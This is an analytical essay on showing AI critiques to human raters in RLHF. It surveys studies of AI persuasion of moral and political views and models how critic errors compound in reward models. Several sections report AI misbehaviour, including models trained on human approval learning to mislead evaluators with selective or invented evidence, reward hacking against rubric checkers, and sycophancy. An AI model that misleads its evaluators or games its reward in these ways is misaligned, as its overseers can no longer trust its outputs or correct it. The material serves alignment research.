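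Raters may also fail to recognize their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 raters chose the better of two AI responses, as in RLHF. In four trials for each rater, the researchers then secretly swapped the responses and treated the rejected one as the rater's choice. Thirty-nine of the 50 did not object to any of the four swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. A few may have noticed without saying so, but a rating platform would still record the wrong label.

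People can also change opinions they have already stated. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants rated products before and after reading an AI-written summary, and their ratings shifted toward the summary.

### Moral advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed that a chatbot could change people's moral judgments. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They showed each participant one of these answers before asking whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of those who read the argument for the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who read the argument against.

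Participants knew that the advice came from a chatbot, and 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed depending on the advice they had seen, almost as much as their actual judgments did. The experiment probably overstates the effect on an average reader, because the researchers counted only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who gave the advice little attention were more likely to be excluded.

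The same researchers then tested the recommendation without arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 70% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT argued for it and 27% after it argued against. Without any argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, which did not differ significantly from the figures with arguments. This challenges the assumption behind critiques that raters weigh the stated reasons. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a painful dilemma. The finding may not extend to a critique of a concrete answer, where a reason can point to something the rater can inspect.

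Longer exchanges can have effects that last after they end. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, under which people must follow certain moral rules whatever the results. The other argued from utilitarian principles, under which the morality of an act depends on its overall consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

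The two groups were alike at the start. Right after the discussions, people who had talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological thinking than the other group, which scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the remaining gaps as evidence that people had absorbed the arguments and were not merely being agreeable. But the principles people came to favor depended on which chatbot the researchers had assigned them, and better understanding of the dilemmas would not obviously produce that pattern.

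*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found even larger shifts, from 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, which grew over the following two weeks. Participants did not know the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and rated it no more convincing than a neutral one. The study had only 53 participants, so the sizes of the shifts are uncertain.

### Political opinions

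*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested whether a biased writing assistant changes people's opinions. More than 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those with no assistant. The assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in whichever direction it favored. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their own view, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

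In March 2026, Mor Naaman's team at Cornell University reported similar results from over 2,500 people writing about issues such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved almost half a point toward the AI assistant's position on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A rater who reads a critique and rejects it could be influenced in the same way.

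The largest experiments are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on a political issue. For comparison, some participants only read a 200-word message from a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more on a 100-point scale than its message did, or 41% more, which implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points. A critique that a rater reads once, without replying, is more like the message than the conversation. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained.

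Unlike in the trolley experiments, content seemed to matter here. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A rater who changes their mind after reading a critique full of specific claims may therefore feel well informed but be wrong about the facts.

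Current AI models are more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), champion debaters who had researched their topics moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of human persuaders. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from how much the AI can say.

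These models were instructed to persuade, and a critic model usually isn't. But in Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4 only labeled quotes, and raters still moved a long way toward its labels. A critic also looks for what is wrong with an answer and seldom has reason to describe what is right.

### Warnings and awareness

Most of these participants did not realize how much the AI had influenced them. In Naaman's experiments, a disclaimer like the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a message telling people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side.

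Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in people's political attitudes by 48%, from a baseline of about 8 points. Telling participants which side the model would argue for as well made no significant difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. It tested British policy issues chosen because AI had been persuasive about them before. A warning about motives may work better than one about mistakes because a biased argument can consist entirely of true statements.

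Halving an assistant's influence on raters is useful only if the influence removed is the misleading part, because a rater who trusts every critique half as much will also miss more real flaws. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the lost influence was misleading, and they call for ways to reduce the influence of manipulative AI while keeping the benefits of accurate AI.

### Advisers who argue from a person's own values

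If people only wanted confirmation, a critic that disagreed with a rater would have limited influence. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people also welcome disagreement that appeals to their own values. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

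- go, because being there shows that you care
- go, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation
- stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself

Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. It received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their option, and 29% for the one that matched only their option. The preference faded when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of them rose from 12% for consulting an adviser to 38% for letting one act on their behalf.

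A critic that could work out a rater's values might therefore get the rater to consider almost any verdict by appealing to those values. But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether anyone changed their mind about a dilemma. They also inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some people who chose the dissenting adviser may already have agreed with it.

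## What a reward model learns from assisted ratings

The experiments described so far end with a person's judgment, but in RLHF such judgments become training data for a reward model. Some errors made by the AI that writes the critiques push ratings in a different direction each time, so they average out. Others are consistent, and they grow in training even though they are barely noticeable in any one rating.

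### Averaging raters who read the same critique

Developers can reduce careless mistakes by collecting several ratings of each answer and averaging them. A simple model, offered as an illustration with invented numbers, shows why this works less well when all the raters have read the same critique. Suppose each answer has a true score, the one that an informed judgment would give it. A rater working alone gives the true score plus an error, and the critic's opinion is also the true score plus an error. A rater who reads the critique ends up somewhere between the two:

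assisted rating = (1 − w) × rater's own judgment + w × critic's judgment

Here w is the rater's reliance on the critic, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). Let σ² be the variance of the raters' errors and τ² the variance of the critic's. If all these errors are unrelated and none leans in a particular direction, the average of n ratings has an error variance of

- σ²/n without the critique
- (1 − w)² × σ²/n + w² × τ² with the critique

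The terms containing n shrink as raters are added, because the raters' own errors partly cancel. The last term doesn't shrink, because the same mistake shifts every rater's rating by the same amount.

If σ² = 1, τ² = 0.25 and w = 0.6, the critic is much more accurate than any one rater, and the assisted variance is 0.16/n + 0.09.

| Raters per answer | Error variance, unassisted | Error variance, assisted |
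|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.122 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.098 |

The critique makes a small group's average rating much more accurate and a large group's less accurate. The error variance of the average is the same with and without the critique when n = (2 − w)/w × σ²/τ², which is just above 9 raters here. The critique gives any two raters' errors a correlation of 0.36 (0.09/0.25). Twenty such raters therefore provide about as much information as 2.6 independent raters of the same individual accuracy, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 2.8.

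A critic doesn't have to do this damage. With 20 raters, a reliance of about w = 0.17 would reduce the error variance of their average to 0.042, slightly better than without the critique. But an individual rater is most accurate at w = 0.8, and if all 20 chose that, the variance of their average would be 0.162, more than three times the unassisted figure. The best w depends on how many raters read the same critique, which a rater can't tell from the answer on the screen.

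The model so far assumes that unassisted raters have no errors in common, which is too generous to them, since raters tend to favor long answers and agreement. If raters share a bias, the bias of their assisted ratings is

(1 − w) × raters' bias + w × critic's bias

If all raters score a certain kind of answer 0.5 too high and the critic does not share this bias, the average squared error for 20 raters is 0.30 without the critique and about 0.14 with it. The critique would still reduce the error with more raters. Critiques therefore help more with mistakes that raters share than with mistakes that cancel out when ratings are averaged.

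### Errors that cancel across answers and errors that don't

A developer can also spread the same number of ratings over more answers, with only one or a few raters for each. The reward model learns what highly rated answers have in common, which averages out many of the critic's mistakes as well as the raters'.

Suppose that 1,000 answers open with a friendly introduction, and five assisted raters score each one. If the critic's mistakes on these answers are unrelated, the average error in the ratings will typically be only about 0.01. Now suppose that the critic always scores these answers 0.25 too low because it treats the introductions as padding. At w = 0.6, the assisted ratings are 0.15 too low on average, and collecting another 10,000 answers won't reduce that error. The reward model learns that introductions are bad, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes the critic's habit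 from something people care about.

The critic's habit could concern length, tone or house style. For example, CriticGPT objected to importing a library under its default name. A single objection like this only adds noise to the ratings, but if the critic raised it every time and raters accepted it, the reward model would learn to give lower scores to code that uses the default name.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces how a shift of this kind passes through each stage of training. It concerns a different cause, the possibility that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer, but the mathematics applies to any shared influence. If a fraction f of the ratings shift by δ, the overall preference probability shifts by f × δ, even if the raters' remaining errors are independent. Correlation between raters separately makes estimates less precise. In the paper's example,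 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

If 20% of ratings shift by 15 percentage points, the probability that raters prefer one answer to another might rise from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this creates a reward gap of about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(β × 0.12). If the system originally wrote the two answers equally often, it will write the favored one about 56% of the time with β = 2 and about 77% of the time with β = 10.

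The paper presents its account of stressed raters as a hypothesis, and the size of any such effect in real RLHF data is unknown. A critique could have a larger influence than stress, because a developer may attach one to every rating, and raters in Schroeder and colleagues' study moved far toward a model's suggestions. The same amplification helps the developer when the critique is right, as in the "/safedir" illustration.

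Experiments on sycophancy support the idea that amplification works in both directions. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had suggested something false. On 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user got higher average scores. Generating more answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

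Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on assisted ratings in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same people choose between answers under three conditions, with a different set of answers for each, and trained a reward model on the results.

| What raters had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting point, before the new ratings | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
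| Also a model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure for checking | 74.2 |

The three sets of answers could differ by up to 0.6 points in how useful they were for training, and only the last gain is clearly larger. That gain is encouraging for assisted ratings, but the help raters got was unlike a ready-made critique. They had to look up factual claims and have code run, and they were not allowed to leave the judgment entirely to a language model. They were therefore gathering evidence more than reading opinions. A benchmark would also not reveal an error that the raters' assistants share with whoever labeled it.

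### Training pressure and the faults that nobody names

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor training signal. The benchmark tests it on a fixed set of answers, but a system in training keeps changing its answers in ways that raise the reward. When the reward rises without the improvement the developer wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had unassisted people judge the output under a time limit. After RLHF, people approved more answers and accepted wrong ones more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for, and some passed the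 evaluators' simple tests while failing harder ones.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and challenged how much of this came from ordinary RLHF, in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the reward model never received the story, and the model being trained received such a short piece of it that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. They reran one experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

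The dispute is useful for thinking about assisted ratings. A reward model without the story can only reward answers that sound right, while one with the story can reward answers that are right. A good critique similarly supplies facts that the rater lacks, though only about the faults that it names. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system's answers are of three kinds and that assisted raters mark down only the faults that the critic mentions. Training with β = 3 has this effect:

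| Kind of answer | Share before training | Reward | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| Has a fault that the critic names | 60% | −1 | 7% |
| Has a fault that the critic never names | 10% | 0 | 23% |

Training raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 70%. But the share of answers with faults the critic doesn't name more than doubles, because the system has moved away from the answers that raters mark down and toward all other answers. These unnamed faults account for 14% of faulty answers before training and 77% afterward. A developer who measured progress with the same critic would report that faults had fallen from 60% to 7%, when they had actually fallen from 70% to 30%.

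Experiments with checklists come closest to testing this. In rubric-based training, a model checks each answer against a list of criteria written for the question, and the reward is the share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on medical and science questions and separated mistakes in applying the checklist from gaps in the checklist itself.

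Mistakes in applying the criteria grew during training when the checker was weak. At each stage of training on the medical questions, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged answers to have newly satisfied. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% later. With a more accurate checker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

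The gaps in the checklist remained even with the better checker. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the checklist, they preferred the trained system on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained system on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and it is hard to list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated.

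*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split on medical questions. Training raised the coverage score by five points but lowered the appropriateness score, which the reward did not include, by 28. The same judge produced both scores, so the difference came from what it checked. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that question.

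These experiments involved no human raters, and AI models made most of the comparisons. Critiques may also work better than checklists because they point out what is wrong with an answer, and so can penalize false statements directly. But critiques often point out omissions, as in Saunders and colleagues' example of the story set in Minecraft, and a system can satisfy that kind of complaint by writing more.

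Strong training can undo an improvement that weak training produced. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flawed answers with very high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards. Suppose half of a system's answers are sound and get a reward of 1. The other half are flawed, and the critic catches 99% of them, which get 0. The remaining 1% look better than the sound answers and get 2. Weak training (β = 1) reduces flawed answers from 50% to 28%. Strong training (β = 10) raises them to 99.5%, nearly all of the kind the critic misses. Mahmoud and colleagues observed a milder reversal with their weak checker, in which scores on an outside medical benchmark peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of the gain.

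### When the critic and the writer share a base model

A critic is especially likely to miss a system's faults if both began as the same model. McAleese and colleagues trained all their versions of CriticGPT and ChatGPT, as well as the reward models, from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If that checkpoint had learned something false about a software library, ChatGPT might write code based on the error, CriticGPT might not flag it, and the reward model might not penalize it. Only the rater could then catch the problem, and the critique they were shown wouldn't mention it.

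Research on AI models as judges suggests that coming from the same model family only partly explains why judges make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges together were about as informative as 2.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

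*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also reports that model family, prompt style and training seed do not simply explain the errors that judges share. Its ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. A critic from another company would therefore probably catch some faults missed by a critic related to the model that wrote the answer, but both would miss many others. These studies measured verdicts, and critiques might overlap less because a critic can raise several points about an answer.

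### Critics that learn from ratings

Critics such as CriticGPT also learn from human ratings. If a critic influences the ratings used to train its successor, the successor can learn the critic's errors.

At OpenAI, a critic could plausibly learn in part from ratings that its predecessor influenced. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT's reward model on ratings of critiques and on as much of ChatGPT's rating data as their computing budget allowed. That influence would arise if raters produced future ChatGPT data with a critic's help and developers trained the next critic on that data in the same way.

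The reliance formula shows what such a loop might do. Suppose that each new critic learns to reproduce the assisted ratings, and that training adds a small error d of its own each time. Then

next critic's bias = (1 − w) × raters' bias + w × current critic's bias + d

With d = 0 and w = 0.6, the first critic's own bias shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round, and its advantages fade in the same way. If the first critic lacks a bias that all raters share, the second has 40% of that bias, the third 64%, and the fourth 78%. Repeating the process slowly returns the critic to the judgment of unassisted raters, which the developer had hoped to improve on.

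Small training errors accumulate because each round carries forward part of the error from earlier rounds. The critic's bias settles at the raters' bias plus d/(1 − w), where d is the error added each round and w is the weight raters give the critic. With d = 0.1, that adds 0.25 at w = 0.6 and 1.0 at w = 0.9. If raters copied the critic completely, the error would grow by 0.1 every round without limit.

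This version of the loop is pessimistic because in it raters learn nothing and ratings are the only source of correction. Recursive reward modeling depends on critiques being easier to check than the answers they describe, in which case raters should be less biased when they judge critics. Contractors also knew about the bugs planted for CriticGPT without relying on any critic. When planting bugs, contractors tried to fool a critic that the researchers updated twice, so newer data concentrated on what newer critics missed.

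McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling. The next step would be a model that helps people judge the critiques. They do not know when it would become worthwhile, or whether critiques would work for it.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

The reward model itself may also write critiques. A conventional reward model outputs only a score for an answer, while a generative reward model writes a comparison of two answers and then picks the better one. Developers usually train a generative reward model by rewarding it when its choice matches the human label.

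Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found a weakness in training a reward model only on which of two answers it chooses. With two options, a model can easily be right for a bad reason. About 20–30% of correct choices by several leading models came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those by one small specialized model. In one example, the model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but its critique described both as factually correct and the first as better structured. The human reviewer had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. Training on the choice alone would reward the model for judging by structure.

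One solution is to use the reasons that people wrote down. The model earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the choice is right and its main arguments resemble those in the human critique. GPT-5-mini measures the resemblance, and agreed with the researchers' labels on about 86% of 49 test cases. Because human critiques are expensive, another model learns to predict the bonus for comparisons that have only a human choice.

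The researchers then used the resulting reward model to train a chatbot. On average, four AI judges preferred its answers in 52.3% of cases and those of a chatbot trained with the choice-only method in 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result. The reward model's critiques had also changed, using words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

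Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in human critiques. A helper model writes a list of points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. A second helper labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique, and the bonus depends on

2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. Omitting both of the last two would give 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The helpers first learn from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. Li and colleagues then extend the method to 48,000 comparisons that have only a human choice. The resulting reward models did better than the alternatives on all seven benchmarks.

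Supervising a reward model's reasons makes it harder for the model to be right by luck, but it also gives an assistant another way to influence the training target. Saunders and colleagues' raters adopted many of the critic's comments and reworded few of them. If raters like these wrote the reference critiques, the reward model would earn its bonus for giving the critic's reasons in nearly the same words. In a design like Li and colleagues', a fault that the critic tended to miss could then be missing from the lists of important points for all 60,000 comparisons, even though people had written critiques for only a fifth of them.

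## Whether an assisted rating is closer to an informed judgment

Once a reward model learns a critic's reasons as well as its verdicts, a great deal depends on whether critiques move raters toward their informed judgment. Developers who show critiques to raters rely on an argument like this:

1. A rater's informed judgment expresses what they value better than their uninformed judgment does.
2. A critique gives the rater relevant truths.
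3. Therefore a rating made after reading a critique is closer to the informed judgment than a rating made without one.

AI critics report hallucinated flaws as well as real ones. Even a critique with no false statements can move a rater further from the judgment they would make if they knew the whole truth, because it may tell them only part of it. Philosophers also dispute whether informed judgments deserve more authority.

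### Why an informed judgment should count for more

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, argues against a simple form of moral relativism in which a person's approval is enough to make something right for them. Under that view, people could never be mistaken, and thinking a question over would be pointless. The same argument applies to ratings. If a rater's first impression of the "/safedir" function were the standard of a good answer, noticing the security hole on a second reading would change the rater's judgment without improving it.

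Full-information theories of value, which base a person's good on their informed desires, try to explain what makes an informed judgment better. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. The desires that survive are the rational ones. Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) treats the informed self as an adviser. For Railton, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of their situation and made no mistakes in reasoning.

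Railton's version suits rating better, because raters usually judge on someone else's behalf. An expert programmer doesn't need a beginner's tutorial but can still say which of two tutorials a beginner should get.

David Enoch objects in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that full-information theories can't justify the corrections they make to people's desires. Sobel quotes his central comparison, to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, it would be right by definition even with a dying battery, and a new battery would improve nothing. Full-information theorists usually hold that people's desires make things good for them. Enoch argues that they therefore have a natural reason to go by people's actual desires, and no reason to go by corrected ones except that the results look more plausible.

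The objection that a critique changes the reaction a rating is meant to record has little force for code. Whether a function opens files outside "/safedir" doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so helping a rater see the security hole makes the rating more accurate. The objection is more serious for jokes, condolence letters and personal advice, where people's reactions are a large part of what makes one answer better than another.

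Sobel's reply covers these cases too. It compares idealization to a careful ice cream tasting. The organizers clean the tasters' palates, make sure they are about equally hungry for each flavor, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. Nobody has to know beforehand which flavor a taster likes best, because the procedure is designed to give tasters an accurate sense of what each flavor tastes like. Similarly, someone who wants a thing because of a false picture of it wants it only as they imagine it, so a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for the thing. A rater who praises a condolence letter without noticing that it names the wrong person has likewise praised the letter only as they imagine it.

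Enoch maintained the objection in a later reply, "Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook". But "Why Idealize?" had allowed an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value instead of describing it. Developers could use this exception, since they need a good training target more than a correct account of what people mean by "good". The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked that idealization can play different roles. He argues that theories grounding value in desire do require some idealizing, though not the kind most of their defenders have in mind.

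Sobel's defense justifies helping a rater see what an answer contains and what it would do, but not telling the rater how to react to things they have already seen. "The letter names the wrong person" therefore counts as information, while "The letter is cold" counts only if the critic can point to the sentences that make it so.

### What an informed judge can no longer see

Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) raises the different problem that becoming fully informed might change a person too much. Norlin's review (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts, the person's fully informed self must be able to empathize with the friends. If the actual person has no empathy, the wishes of that informed self may mean nothing to them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has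 no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would want it.

Norlin points out that this objection applies only to theories in which the adviser knows everything. A theory based on what a person would want if they knew all that they are capable of knowing might avoid it, and Rosati's own account relies on ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A rater who reads a 200-word critique is much closer to those conditions than to omniscience. The objection would apply more to a long training course that changed what raters cared about.

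Rosati also argued that full-information theories can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. On this view, a rater who is easily flattered but would like not to be has a reason of their own to welcome a critique that points out flattery.

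A third difficulty is that one judge may be unable to appreciate very different options. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the full-information approach "unworkable" for this reason. For example, an informed judge might have to compare all the first kisses a person could have. After many of them, the judge can't experience another the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. If the judge forgot each kiss before the next, each would feel like the first, but somebody would then have to combine the separate verdicts.

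An unassisted rating contains evidence about how an answer strikes a first-time reader, and showing the rater a critique can remove that evidence. Suppose a chatbot writes a detective story, and a critique objects that a clue in the second chapter gives away the gardener too early. The rater now knows who did it and can't find out whether they would have guessed. Or suppose an explanation for beginners skips a step, and a critique supplies it. When the rater goes back to the explanation, it may seem perfectly clear.

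*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate on the forum LessWrong, describes several replies. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from facts about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do in everyday decisions. The summary adds that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, which no practical moral system can offer.

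A developer only needs the informed rater to be a better guide than the uninformed one. Sobel came to a similar view. In 2009 he still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available, but he conceded that the reply to Enoch left the problem of first kisses unsolved.

The defense of informed judgments also depends on information changing judgments by giving people reasons. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on Brandt's theory, objects that cognitive psychotherapy confuses deliberation with conditioning. Vividly repeating a fact to oneself can weaken a desire by association, as repeated exposure weakens a phobia, without showing that anything was wrong with the desire. Repeated critiques could affect raters in the same way. After reading 500 critiques that call friendly openings "padding", a rater may dislike friendly openings, either because they have learned something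 about wasted reading time or only because they now associate friendliness with criticism.

### When a true critique moves a rating the wrong way

Even if a rater's informed judgment is the right standard, an accurate critique may move their rating further from it by covering only part of what they missed. For example, a rater might give an answer 5 out of 10 after overlooking a flaw that would lower the score by 2 and merits that would raise it by 3. If they knew everything, they would give it 6. A critique that accurately names only the flaw lowers their rating to 3, so they are now 3 points off instead of 1.

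Whether a critique helps depends on how the merits a rater overlooked compare in size with the overlooked flaws. If a rater overlooks flaws worth F points and merits worth M points, the unassisted rating is off by the difference between F and M. If the critique then names all the flaws and none of the merits, the assisted rating is too low by M, so it is closer to the informed rating only if F is more than twice M.

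| Overlooked flaws | Overlooked merits | Informed rating | Unassisted rating | Rating after a flaws-only critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 (off by 1) | 3 (off by 3) |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 (off by 1) | 3 (off by 1) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 (off by 1.5) | 3 (off by 0.5) |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 (off by 2) | 3 (exact) |

A defender of critiques can reply that the bottom rows are typical. Raters mostly overlook flaws, because a model trained to please them makes an answer's good points easy to see. This is probably right for fluent summaries and tidy code. In Saunders and colleagues' study, unassisted raters missed most of the planted flaws.

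The reply is weaker when a merit looks like a fault. A safe version of the "/safedir" function may seem clumsy because it takes extra lines to work out where symlinks lead, and a critic that reports only flaws won't explain what those lines are for. An answer that omits a precise figure because the evidence is poor may seem vague to a rater who doesn't know that, and a critic looking for faults might list the vagueness as one.

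Another reply is that raters in RLHF usually compare two answers, and critiques of both will leave out merits on both sides. If the omitted merits are equal, the omissions cancel. For example, answer A, the one worth 6, might be compared with an answer B that also looks worth 5 but has an overlooked flaw that takes off 1 point and overlooked merits that add 3. The informed ratings are 6 for A and 7 for B. After critiques, the ratings are 3 and 4. Both are 3 points too low, but the gap between them is correct, and the reward model learns only from that gap.

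Now suppose B's overlooked merits are worth only half a point. The informed ratings are 6 for A and 4.5 for B, so a fully informed rater would choose A. Without critiques, the rater scores the two equally. After reading the critiques, they give A a 3 and B a 4, and choose B. The omitted merits cancel out when the two answers are of the same kind, but not when one attempts more. An ambitious answer has more places to go wrong and more ways to be useful, so a critic that names only flaws will tend to favor the answer that attempts less.

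### Two critics who tell the truth

Adding merits to the critique would fix the examples above, but it wouldn't settle how much attention each true statement should get. Suppose someone asks why the moon has phases, and two answers both correctly explain that we see different amounts of the moon's sunlit half as it circles the Earth. Answer A is friendly, but mentions in passing that new moons come every 27.3 days. That is how long the moon takes to orbit the Earth, and new moons are about 29.5 days apart. Answer B gives the right figure, but opens by remarking that most children learn this at school.

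A rater who consistently cares about accuracy and courtesy chooses response B after a critic correctly points out a wrong figure in response A. On another day, the same rater chooses A after another critic correctly points out B's condescending opening.

The rater could read both critiques, and would certainly be better informed for it. But they would then have to decide how much a wrong figure matters in an answer to a question about something else, and the wording of the critique affects that too. A critic could describe the slip in A in at least three ways:

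- the answer contains a factual error
- the answer is two days out on the length of the moon's cycle
- the answer gives the time for one orbit instead of the time between new moons

All three are true, but the first sounds serious and the third sounds like an easy mistake for a knowledgeable person to make.

The philosopher David Velleman makes a version of this point against Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988). The same facts can be represented in different ways, and different representations move people differently. The question of what someone would want if they represented all the facts vividly may have no single answer, because it leaves open which representations they would use. More information doesn't remove the difficulty, since each additional fact also has to be represented in some way.

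A developer who chooses between the two critics is therefore choosing how much weight the trained model will give to accuracy and to courtesy. The choice hardly matters in one comparison, but over 100,000 the reward model would learn to favor precise answers even when they are a little condescending, or courteous answers even when they are a little less precise. Each rater could still sincerely say that they had only followed their own values. The experiments with suggested labels make it plausible that raters would go along with either critic.

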